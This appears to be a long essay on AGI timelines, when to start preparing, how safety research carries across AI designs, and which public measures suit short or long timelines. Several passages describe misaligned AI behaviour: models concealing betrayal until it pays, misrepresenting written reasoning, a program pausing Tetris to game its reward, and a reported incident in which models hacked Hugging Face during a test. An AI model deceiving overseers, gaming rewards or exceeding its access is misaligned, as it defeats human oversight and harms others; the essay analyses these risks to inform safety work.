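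Some researchers are already looking for methods beyond scaling. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, expects 2026 to begin a new age of research after five years of scaling, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). His company has raised $3 billion. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes other well-funded attempts, though it finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

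The less likely scaling is to succeed, the more a loss of funding would matter. Suppose that a stall in scaling would reduce funding enough to halve the chance of finding a transformer-sized breakthrough in time, from 53% to 26%. Someone who gives scaling a 50% chance of reaching AGI within ten years would lower their forecast of AGI in that time from 76% to 63%. Someone who gives scaling only a 10% chance would go from 57% to 34%, because most of their forecast depends on people continuing to pay for research after scaling stalls.

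## When preparation should begin

A reasonable person could put the chance of AGI arriving within ten years anywhere from 20% to 81%, depending on how well they expect scaling to work and how many breakthroughs they think are missing. People who disagree that much may still agree about what to do this year, because some preparations require so few resources that they are worthwhile even at a 20% chance.

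### Cost, loss and probability

Let p be the probability that people will need a measure before they could finish it by starting later. Let L be the loss it would avoid in that case, and C its cost. The measure is worth starting now if

p × L > C,

which is the same as p > C/L. L includes only the loss that the measure itself prevents, so a plan that cuts a loss of 100 by a fifth has an L of 20.

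Suppose a cheap measure costs 1, an expensive one costs 10, and each would avoid a loss of 20. The cheap measure is worth starting if p is above 5%, and the expensive one if p is above 50%.

Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) provides realistic probabilities for a sceptic and a believer. Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI will speed up its own development enough to surpass all human experts within about three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts it above 50%. If people would need both measures only in that case, the decisions are:

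| Probability | Expected loss avoided | Measure costing 1 | Measure costing 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (almost sure it won't happen) | 0.4 | Wait | Wait |
| 15% (the middle of Erdil's range) | 3 | Start | Wait |
| 55% (a view like Kokotajlo's) | 11 | Start | Start |

Using Kokotajlo's probability instead of Erdil's changes the decision about the expensive measure but not the cheap one. Similarly, they agree that society needs a workable plan, and that antagonising China is a mistake if superintelligence will require a global treaty. But Kokotajlo wants to slow the AI companies down substantially, while Erdil thinks it is too early for a pause.

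Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, favours a pause now. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano estimates about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. He wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. If someone stole a very powerful model, its developer could no longer slow down, even after seeing it go wrong. If a pause halved a 10% risk, it would be worth up to 5% of the loss from a takeover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. Halving that risk would be worth up to a quarter of the loss.

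### How long laws and research take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal had hardly considered. The Act came into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not fine makers of such models until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. *Hassabis rückt seine AGI-Prognose auf zwei bis drei Jahre vor* (Dobler, 2026) discusses the Act's deadlines for companies alongside Hassabis's latest AGI forecast. A law proposed today on the same schedule would take full effect in early 2032.

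Safety research can take years to reach the public. In June 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on which of two results people preferred, and used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The method became a standard way to make language models follow instructions, but it reached the general public only with ChatGPT in November 2022, almost five and a half years later.

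Institutions can be set up much faster. The British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. This required money and staff but no new law.

Several prominent forecasts from autumn 2026 put AGI less than five years away. One is Shane Legg's, reported in Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

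| Forecaster | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence, if nobody slows down | One-in-three chance by November 2027 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Hassabis | AGI with the full range of human abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation of work | Median of 2040 |

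If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027 and full AGI followed three to six years later, as Legg estimates, full AGI would arrive between late 2030 and late 2033. A law proposed today might or might not be ready by then.

These forecasts also change. According to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻, Hassabis said in about June that AGI was three to five years away, give or take a year, and by October he said two to three. The middle of his range moved from mid-2030 to early 2029, so a four-year project begun in June would finish just in time under the first forecast but more than a year late under the second. Erdil has also shortened his forecast since 2025, when he and Tamay Besiroglu told Patel that AGI would take another three decades.

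Forecasters' records give some idea of how far to trust them. Todd found that over the last 18 months, superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, underestimated AI progress the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. If the same ratio held over longer periods, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record for optimists. Of the five predictions it had settled by September, only one came true, a gold-medal score at the mathematics olympiad. But it deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are probably worse than average.

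### What a two-year delay costs

Suppose a government delays its decision on a measure by two years. The delay matters only if AGI arrives after the measure would have been ready without the delay, but before it is actually ready. Otherwise, the measure is either ready in time despite the delay or would have been too late even without it. The table gives the probability that the delay matters, assuming that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it has not arrived already.

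| Median forecast for AGI | Measure that takes six months | Measure that takes five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 33% | 12% |
| 14 years (2040) | 9% | 7% |
| 30 years | 4% | 4% |

For a measure that takes five years to put in place, a tenfold difference in the forecast changes the value of starting now only threefold. Someone who expects AGI in three years has a 69% chance of being too late even if they start immediately. That person has more reason to choose quick measures, or to look for faster versions of slow ones, than to begin another law that would take as long as the AI Act.

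Even a 4% or 7% chance can justify an expensive measure if the government would adopt it in two years anyway, because starting now only brings the cost forward. If money earns 4% a year, paying 10 two years early costs about 0.8, so a 4% chance of avoiding a loss of 20 is enough to justify paying early. This doesn't apply to a halt in AI development, which costs more for every year it lasts.

### Waiting for an alarm

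Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017, in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, that no clear sign of approaching AGI will come in time, though many people would rather wait for one before preparing. He starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which groups of three students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

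Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so leaving isn't embarrassing. He thinks there will be plenty of signs that AGI is coming, but people will always be able to argue about what they mean.

Yudkowsky's historical examples are about experts who didn't foresee their own success. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. These examples show that an expert who can't see how to do something may feel the same two years before it happens as 50 years before. They don't show that AGI is near, because Yudkowsky chose cases in which the technology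 arrived earlier than predicted, and he grants that people also said "fifty years" when it was true.

One reader compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The average wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 appears, so anyone who has to be ready for the 1 must be ready from the first roll.

Yudkowsky also doubts that confident forecasts that AGI is far off are based on any model of progress. At a conference where well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two people tentatively answered. One named emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other a large improvement at working out what a pronoun refers to when that takes common sense. He argued that someone who can rule out AGI for decades should find it easy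 to rule out much smaller achievements for two years.

He predicted that people would never be able to discuss AGI as imminent without worrying that they looked foolish, but the heads of leading laboratories now do so in newspaper interviews. He was right that people wouldn't agree on a sign that AGI was near. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad as an example of a sign that could have worked, if enough people had agreed in advance that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. AI has since reached that standard without producing any such agreement. People still disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI, so they are unlikely to agree that AGI is five years away, as a five-year law would require.

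Governments may not need everybody to agree, though. Another reader pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them from childhood. A government could choose a fairly arbitrary milestone, announce what it will do when AI reaches it, and rehearse. But it would have to do this before AI reached the milestone, so some preparation would still have to start now.

### When uncertainty is a reason to relax

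In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that nobody can foresee the effects of such a large change, just as people who saw the first printing presses had no idea what would follow. He recommends "radical agnosticism" and considers every specific scenario unlikely, including one where AI destroys humanity. He also thinks arguing about the future makes people too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe destruction than to imagine how a changed world would work. He believes the long period without radical technological change is ending anyway, so he would go ahead with AI and try to get something good from it.

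Scott Alexander calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Someone commits it by arguing that because nobody has any idea how things will go, they will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth, a case where nobody would be reassured by not knowing what to expect.

Alexander rejects several ways to rescue the argument. One is that inventions almost never kill everybody, so the chance of extinction should start near zero. He replies that one could equally count the times a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one, which would put the chance near 100%. Another is that extinction is only one of 100 possible outcomes, so it has a 1% chance. But the outcomes needn't be equally likely, and anyone can lower the percentage by listing more of them. He also rejects treating an unproven danger as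 impossible, as some doctors did early in 2020 when no study had yet shown that the new coronavirus spread between people.

His criticism succeeds as an argument against doing nothing, but he struggles to replace Cowen's vague probability with a better one. He says we should assign 50% to a statement we know nothing about. By that rule, "AGI arrives within five years" and "AGI arrives within 50 years" would both get 50%, leaving no chance that it arrives in the 45 years in between. Dividing the future into 100 outcomes has the same problem.

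Cowen doesn't quite commit the fallacy either. He supports research on making AI do what people intend, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, but he rejects a halt. Someone with a low but uncertain p who followed the rule would make the same choices, because the research requires little sacrifice and a halt would require a lot.

### What the case for waiting defeats

The best reason to wait is that preparing too early can do harm. According to 澎湃新闻, Hassabis says that people who rush to regulate a technology before they understand it will almost certainly get the rules wrong, and that wrong rules are worse than none. The AI Act partly supports his view, since the EU had to change it substantially after ChatGPT. AI Forecast Ledger also lists Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years.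 Training a radiologist takes about ten years, so a country that had taken his advice would have a shortage now.

The rule can include such harms as part of C. Suppose a measure costs 1 to carry out and has a 30% chance of being so badly designed that it does harm worth 5. Its expected cost is then 2.5, and the rule requires a probability of 12.5% instead of 5%. Diverting people from work on present harms also raises the cost. If a team of investigators could prevent a loss of 3 by working on AI-assisted fraud, moving them to AGI preparation costs at least 3, even if their salaries come to only 1. That requires a probability of 15%, which is the middle of Erdil's range.

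These objections are decisive against measures that depend on details of a technology nobody has seen, such as a law prescribing how an AGI must be built, and against measures that are hard to undo, such as a decision to stop training people for a whole profession. They also count against a long halt to AI development for anyone who shares Erdil's probabilities. One argument for waiting in his discussion with Kokotajlo was that "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." An expensive measure needs public support to last, and a government that acts before it has that support may find it harder to act again.

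The objections are much weaker against measures that help people find out what AI can do or that protect against existing dangers. Hassabis himself wants a US-led standards body to test the most advanced models before release, and to slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). It would resemble FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. In July, he also called for "urgent action" in the "precious window" before AGI (TechRadar, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*). These views are consistent because testers can change their tests as the technology develops, while changing a law takes years.

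Governments can also divide an expensive measure into stages. Suppose a law takes five years to put in place, and drafting it takes two of those years and a tenth of the total cost. A government can pay for the draft now and decide about the rest when it knows more. If it then needs the law, it can have it in three years instead of five.

### Why a limit matters more than a best estimate

Two people can have the same best estimate of when AGI will arrive and still need to act differently. Suppose both have a median of 2040, but the first is sure that AGI will arrive between 2038 and 2042, while the second thinks that in every year before it arrives, it has the same chance of arriving. The first gives AGI no chance of arriving within five years, and the second gives it 22%. The rule depends on this chance of an early arrival, which the median doesn't determine.

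The argument from scaling gives a minimum for that chance. In the earlier example, a 60% chance that scaling works meant at least a 30% chance that AGI costs under $1 trillion. Suppose developers would spend that much before a delayed measure was ready, but not before one started now. Then p is at least 30%, and other routes to AGI could only raise it. The cheap measure is clearly worth starting, and remains so as long as the chance that scaling works is at least 10%.

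This doesn't settle whether to take the expensive measure, since 30% is below 50%. The measure's supporters also have to estimate how likely AGI is to arrive by other routes, and how soon. The limit on AGI's difficulty also has to be low enough for someone to reach within the period in question. The computation needed to repeat evolution is one such limit, but developers might take a century to afford it, so it gives almost no minimum probability of AGI in the next ten years.

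Someone who wants to put off the inexpensive measure needs a reason to be at least 95% sure that AGI is too hard to arrive early. Evidence that scaling is failing wouldn't be enough.

### When the probabilities are too vague

Experts' probability estimates can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Yudkowsky cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues (2017) of 352 researchers who had presented at two leading machine-learning conferences. Those asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people gave a median of 121 years. Those asked about every task gave a median of 44 years, even though a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. If the chance is the same every year, these medians amount to a 6% and a 15% chance within ten years. Both are above 5%, so the difference in wording would not have changed the decision about a cheap measure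 needed within those ten years.

If a person's range runs from 2% to 60%, it includes both thresholds, so the rule doesn't settle whether to start either measure. One can then compare the worst mistakes. Skipping the cheap measure when the true probability is 60% gives up an expected gain of 11, while starting it when the probability is 2% has an expected loss of 0.6. For the expensive measure, the worst mistake from skipping it is 2 and the worst from starting it is 9.6. Someone who wants to keep the worst mistake small would therefore start the cheap measure and delay the expensive one. This choice still depends on the ends of the range, which are also guesses.

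The rule also fails when people treat human extinction as infinitely bad. Any probability of extinction above zero then justifies any measure that might reduce it, however drastic, including measures that conflict, such as stopping AI development and racing to build a safe AGI before somebody builds a dangerous one. To choose between them, people have to estimate how much each would change the risk. A measure may also hasten or delay AGI. Christiano's one-in-three chance assumes that nobody slows down, so a government considering a pause needs a second forecast that assumes companies do.

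## Safety research when the kind of AGI is uncertain

Early preparation is worthwhile only if it suits the kind of AGI that is eventually built. Scaling language models is a known route to AGI, so it limits how hard AGI can be to build and gives safety researchers a particular kind of system to study. If AGI comes from another method, some of what they learn may be useless.

### Starting from known methods

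In his 2016 essay on prosaic AGI, Christiano answered people who wanted to put off work on AI safety until AGI arrived. He wrote that if AGI might need no new ideas, researchers may already know what kind of system they will have to make safe, and if they can't do useful work on it now, they have a problem. Building such an AGI wouldn't teach them much about controlling it, because by definition it involves no discovery about how intelligence works. He thought having the finished system might make researchers several times more efficient, but that this wouldn't be enough if they had no idea how to proceed.

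He also calculated how much researchers can lose by not knowing AGI's design. Suppose AGI could have any of four equally likely designs, and each needs a completely different safety method. A team that works on only one method has a one-in-four chance of choosing correctly, so knowing the design in advance would make its work at most four times as valuable.

Christiano guessed that an hour of safety work was perhaps ten times as important if AGI arrived within 15 years as it would be otherwise. If AGI comes early, fewer people will have worked on safety, so each hour matters more. An early AGI is also more likely to use known methods. The 15-year period ends in November 2031, and Hassabis now expects AGI before then.

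Another advantage is that researchers can test their proposals on existing AI systems. AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* describes the research as relatively concrete for this reason. One proposal is to train AI systems on human preferences. Christiano and colleagues first tried this on simulated robots, seven months after his essay, and developers later used it on language models, so at least one safety method has already carried over from one kind of AI to another.

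Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that nobody could make a prosaic AGI safe without understanding intelligence much more deeply. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution. Showing this would be important, because developers would then have to agree not to build such systems. A commenter, TurnTrout, questioned the claim in Christiano's essay that nobody could use reinforcement learning to carry out human wishes, suggesting that well-chosen rewards might produce a mind that does so. Christiano answered that nobody knows how to choose such rewards.

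### Readable agents and trained agents

In 2023, Owen Cotton-Barratt complained that too much work on AI risk treated "transformative AI" as a black box and tried to plan around it. He advised people to consider what kinds of AI might be built, because different dangers need different plans. If an early, clumsy agent might escape and do damage, developers need to monitor what models can do and restrict who can build agents from them. If AI might speed up dangerous research before safety research, people need to decide which research to automate first. He listed eight such dangers and wasn't comfortable putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from any of them below 1%.

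Considering how AI systems work internally also led Cotton-Barratt to prefer scaffolding as a way of building agents. A plain language model only predicts text, so a developer has to add something to make it pursue a goal. In scaffolding, a program gives the model a written goal, asks for a plan and passes each step to another copy of the model. The goal and the plan are in ordinary language, so people can read the system's reasoning and change its goal. The other option is to train the model further and reward it for completing whole tasks, which may produce an agent whose goals are hidden in its parameters. Cotton-Barratt approved of further training to make answers truthful and helpful, but wanted developers to avoid using it to make agents effective in the outside world.

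The main threat to this plan is the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have repeatedly overtaken systems with knowledge built in by hand. An agent trained as a whole for results might therefore outperform any readable design. Cotton-Barratt replied that developers could search for better designs among the readable ones and accept some loss of efficiency.

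Developers have mostly done the opposite. Training after pretraining, much of it reinforcement learning, now uses at least as much computation as pretraining. Reasoning models still write out their thoughts, so people can read some of what they are doing. But Cotton-Barratt had warned about combining readable reasoning with goals learned in training, because an agent with such goals may have reasons to misrepresent its thoughts. Developers could give models less reason to disguise their written reasoning by never rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself.

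Steven Byrnes gives a further reason for concern in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). Pretraining makes a model copy human behaviour, and when people are nice in writing, they usually aren't preparing to betray someone. Training on preferences then removes most rude and incoherent behaviour. But it can't separate a model that is nice from one that is nice only until betrayal benefits it, because both behave the same way until then. He argues that rewarding a model for getting results by any means favours the second kind.

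In 2025, Byrnes still attributed about 99% of models' abilities to pretraining. He gave a partly invented example in which a model's chance of finding a difficult proof rises from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 0.1% during pretraining, and to 30% by the end of training. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for 95% of that rise. He said people should worry more about deception if reinforcement learning grew enough to change this balance. Its share of computation has grown, but he thought most of that computation went into generating attempts and relatively little into changing the parameters, so its share of computation isn't a reliable measure of its influence. Even so, models have since found proofs that no person had written, which suggests that reinforcement learning now contributes more than he estimated.

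### Planning for a brain-like method

Byrnes doubts that language models will reach AGI, and worries more about a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. He expects somebody to discover or reinvent the learning method of the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. In *What’s the problem & Why work on it now?* (2022), he sees "hardly any overlap" between making a system that learns this way safe and making a language model safe. He thinks such a system would have more in common with the programs that learned Atari games and Go by reinforcement learning in the 2010s than language models do.

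Language models and brain-like AI would get their goals differently. A language model trained on stories about people queueing for ice cream becomes more likely to write what those people would say. A brain-like system that sees a man queueing learns that queues lead to ice cream, but it won't want to join one unless it already wants ice cream. What it wants depends on its reward function, the part of the program that scores what happens. Most people have inborn drives to care about others and follow norms, but nobody knows how to write such drives as code. Programs also exploit mistakes in their reward functions, as one did when it paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing.

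Byrnes gives several reasons to work on safety before the method for building AGI exists. Early results could influence which kind of AGI people try to build. Nobody knows how long the safety problem will take to solve. Even a correct argument that some design is dangerous might take decades to convince everyone, as the arguments for evolution and plate tectonics did. As an example of the right order, he cites Enrico Fermi, who invented control rods before starting to build the first nuclear reactor.

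There may be little time to prepare later. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that once the new method seems clearly relevant to AGI, reaching superintelligence will take at most about 30 person-years of research and two calendar years. If he is right, preparation has to happen while the method can do little more than toy demonstrations.

Byrnes made this case in an essay addressed to Dileep George, a researcher at Google DeepMind who also thinks the cortex may show how to build AGI. George compares language models to airships, and researchers like himself to the Wright brothers. In an interview, he had said that if AI causes problems during its gradual development, people will notice and adapt.

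Byrnes answered that few people pay attention to George's work now, and few will until it does something important much better than language models. By then it might be only a couple of years from being dangerous, or already dangerous. He also argued that danger can grow without causing noticeable trouble. People planning a coup often wait until they expect to win, and a capable AI could do the same. He wants researchers like George to work out how to give such a system good motives before they work out how it learns.

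Much of this depends on a sudden jump in ability, which Byrnes concedes is rare for very profitable technologies. If a brain-like method took 10 years to go from useful to superhuman, George's approach would have a much better chance. It could still fail if the safety problem took 20 years to solve.

Another possibility, raised by one reader, is that a language model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP might be clumsy and unsuitable for many purposes, but just good enough to develop a better kind of AI within another year or two. The reader knew of no argument that could rule this out before somebody tried. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, developers will reach that scale in early 2030.

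Byrnes replied that his essay was about the case in which people invent the new method. He said many safety researchers think this is more than 10% likely, which is enough to justify planning for it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that language models will help with the discovery only as other research software does. He compares the missing method to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had found despite a $1 million prize. A mathematician working with Claude found a proof in November 2026, so Byrnes's prediction now looks doubtful. If language models do help find a brain-like method, it will arrive sooner, which strengthens his case for early preparation. The safety of language models would also matter more, since people would be relying on them to design their successor.

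### What would survive a change of method

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* presents a family tree of AI, and how much safety work carries over to a new method depends on where that method would branch off. If researchers kept deep learning but replaced the transformer, safety methods that work on any deep network would still apply. Methods that rely on reading a model's chain of thought would apply only if the new system also reasoned in words.

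**Interpretability** researchers try to find out what the numbers inside a network represent. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to contain a large learned model too, perhaps with trillions of parameters, so people would still need general tools for this. Techniques designed for transformer layers and detailed maps of particular models would mostly not carry over. Even a good map of the new system would go out of date as the system learned and its parameters changed. Cotton-Barratt suspected that only language models could easily produce agents that are readable by design, and that the successors to language models would be much harder to understand.

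**Tests for dangerous abilities** should carry over better to a different kind of AI. A test of whether an AI can break into a computer network or help someone make a biological weapon doesn't depend on how the AI works. Testers would also keep their laboratories, their experience and their agreements with companies. But they would need new ways of getting a system to show its full ability, since prompts might no longer work.

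Testers would also learn less from a single test before release because, as Byrnes points out, an AI that keeps learning may fail a test and work out the answer later. They would have to keep testing the system while people used it, and measure how quickly it learned as well as what it could already do. Byrnes also thinks one gaming GPU might be enough to train a brain-like AGI, in which case a small group could build one without testers knowing about it.

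Byrnes expects research on **specifying good goals** to carry over the least. A developer can tell a language model to be helpful and honest, and the model has been trained on enough human writing to interpret that roughly as intended. Developers of a brain-like AGI would have to write a reward function, and wouldn't know what to put in it.

They could try to fill it with a second network trained to predict which behaviour people approve of. Byrnes thinks this would fail. With language models, preference training only adjusts behaviour that pretraining has already produced, and developers limit how far it can change the model. A brain-like AGI would build all its behaviour from the reward, so it would search much harder for actions that the second network wrongly approves of. It might also learn to avoid getting caught rather than to behave well. The simulated robot that learned a backflip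 is some evidence against him, because its behaviour did come from rewards based on human preferences, though it had no way to deceive its judges.

Byrnes describes his two plans in *My AGI safety research* (2025). One is to shape the AI's desires directly, for example by making it want to follow the law. The other is to work out how the brain produces compassion and respect for norms, and write a reward function that does something similar. He thinks both have severe problems. Human social instincts, for example, may lead to good behaviour only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives among people of roughly equal power. Whatever the method, people would still have to decide what they should want an AGI to do, and it would still be difficult to reward honesty without also rewarding skilful deception.

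### How a funder might divide the money

Byrnes recommends that different researchers plan for different kinds of AGI as a hedge, and he thinks brain-like AGI gets far too little attention. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

Suppose the world spends $95 million a year on the safety of language models and $5 million on the safety of brain-like AI, and a funder has another $20 million. The funder thinks there is an 80% chance that the first AGI will be a language model with some additions, and a 20% chance that it will be brain-like. Suppose also that each doubling of the money spent on one kind of safety brings the same benefit if that kind of AGI arrives. If x is the total spent on language models and y the total spent on brain-like AI, the expected benefit is proportional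 to

0.8 ln x + 0.2 ln y.

This is highest when x and y are in the same proportion as the probabilities, so x is $96 million and y is $24 million. The funder should therefore give $1 million to language-model safety and $19 million to brain-like safety. The table shows how the answer changes when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Language models | Brain-like AI |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $1 million | $19 million |
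| A tenth of language-model safety work also helps with brain-like AI | $11.7 million | $8.3 million |
| Work is worth twice as much if AGI is a language model, because it comes sooner | $11.7 million | $8.3 million |
| Work is worth ten times as much in that case | $20 million | nothing |
| Half the time, a language-model AGI soon invents a brain-like one | nothing | $20 million |

The factor of ten is Christiano's guess for AGI within 15 years, and it applies only if brain-like AGI would take longer than that. Byrnes guesses that AGI is 5 to 25 years away, so the difference in timing may be small. The last row assumes that the language model couldn't also do the safety research for its successor.

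The formula also leaves out how many people can do the work. In the first row, spending on safety research for brain-like AGI would rise almost fivefold, and the funder might need several years to train enough researchers to use that much money well.

Projects that help with both kinds of AGI are especially valuable. At the best split in the first row, a dollar that counts fully towards both programmes does twice as much good as a dollar that counts towards only one. For example, a funder could pay researchers to measure whether a language model's goals change when its parameters keep changing as it works.

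## Public measures under the short route and the long one

Governments are less able to hedge than research funders. A funder who is unsure what kind of AGI will come can split the money between two research programmes, but a law either requires approval for new models or it doesn't. Governments can start with public measures that are useful whether AGI arrives in three years or in thirty.

| Measure | If AGI comes soon | If AGI is decades away |
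|---|---|---|
| Independent testing, incident reporting, defence against cyber and biological attack, government expertise | Useful | Useful |
| Approval before release, limits on the pace of training, international agreement | Possibly essential | Costly, with little benefit |
| Slow reforms of education, work and taxation | Mostly too late | Most useful |
| Open release of powerful models | Could put dangerous systems beyond anyone's control | Spreads power and helps defenders |

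### Measures that pay either way

In independent testing, people who don't work for the developer examine a system before release and continue afterwards. An example from hospitals shows why this is worthwhile even without AGI. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, which looked accurate when the company tested it but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its accuracy in the company's tests came partly from what doctors already knew.

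Testers of the largest models also need to see how a company works. METR could examine AI research at Anthropic only because the company allowed it to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that the law require every leading company to give evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Anthropic has begun to do this voluntarily.

Incident reporting requires a company to tell a public body when its system causes harm or nearly does. That body can look for patterns and warn other companies, as aviation authorities do after a near miss. Such a rule might have helped this summer. According to Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what was in effect a shared message board. The company noticed only after its models had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test.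 A reporting rule could have led other developers to check their own systems at once, though it couldn't have revealed the message board before OpenAI knew about it. If progress stopped tomorrow, today's models would still cause accidents that the public knew little about. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, so it misses incidents that journalists don't cover.

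Defending against cyberattacks mostly means finding and repairing flaws before an attacker uses them. AI can already help, as it did with the Linux kernel. Narayanan and Kapoor think that automated searches for flaws tend to favour defenders, as long as defenders use them, so governments could pay the maintainers of widely used software to run them. Some of this work is already urgent. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency called for "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic.

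Society can also build biological defences without knowing how capable AI will become. Someone who gets instructions for a weapon from a chatbot still has to obtain the materials and equipment. Restricting access to these works equally well against an attacker who found the instructions in a library. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. Health agencies can look for new pathogens in sewage, which would also help in a natural pandemic. These defences are designed for human attackers, though, and might not stop an AI that was better at biology than their designers.

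All of this needs officials who can tell a good test from a bad one. Without them, governments make mistakes even with simple systems, as New York City did when its chatbot told businesses to break the law. Officials can also use games to rehearse. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games run by the research organisation RAND, in which players responded to severe economic disruption caused by AI and then listed the capabilities and plans they would want ready. A game can show that nobody knows who has the authority to act, but it can't prepare players for a problem that neither they nor the designers thought of.

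### Why resilience suits an uncertain future

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their factories around the motors. Narayanan and Kapoor think businesses will have to reorganise similarly for AI, however quickly the models improve. They also consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, an incoherent idea.

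Their policy advice doesn't depend on accepting that forecast. They reject weighing costs against probabilities, as the rule for starting early does, because estimates of AI risk aren't based on similar past events or a precise model, and often differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that would still be helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turned out to be wrong.

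They call this approach resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and keep functioning. Its "no regret" policies include protecting the free press and fair labour markets, building expertise, and developing direct defences and early warning systems. They also support competition, open models and having several regulators, but admit that these could make a superintelligence harder to control, so for now they would pursue them cautiously and prepare to change course. They later added in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes.

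The no-regret measures are easy to defend because someone who expects AGI in 2028 has as much reason to want them as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Resilience is harder to defend as a complete strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks come mainly from its use, not its development, yet OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. They also expect caution to keep AI out of high-stakes uses until it is reliable. AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* answers with the example of a hugely influential website that had just released an untested update. More fundamentally, resilience relies on surviving the first failure and learning from it. Hospitals could do that with a bad sepsis tool, but people might not get a second chance if they lost control of an AI and couldn't switch it off.

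### Measures for an early AGI

Under an approval system like the one for new medicines, a developer must submit each advanced model for testing, and the government can refuse to allow its release. If AGI is far off, the system delays many useful products to catch a few dangerous ones that ordinary liability law might have dealt with. If AGI is near, approval before release may come too late, because a developer can use a new model for its own research for months without selling it. The rule therefore has to cover internal use as well.

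Limits on pace apply to that internal use. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve later ones. At present, as soon as each model is ready, it can help build its successor. The wait would interrupt this cycle and give people time to study each model first.

Two analyses estimate how much time this would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates how much the rule would delay superintelligence.

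| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | | | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | |

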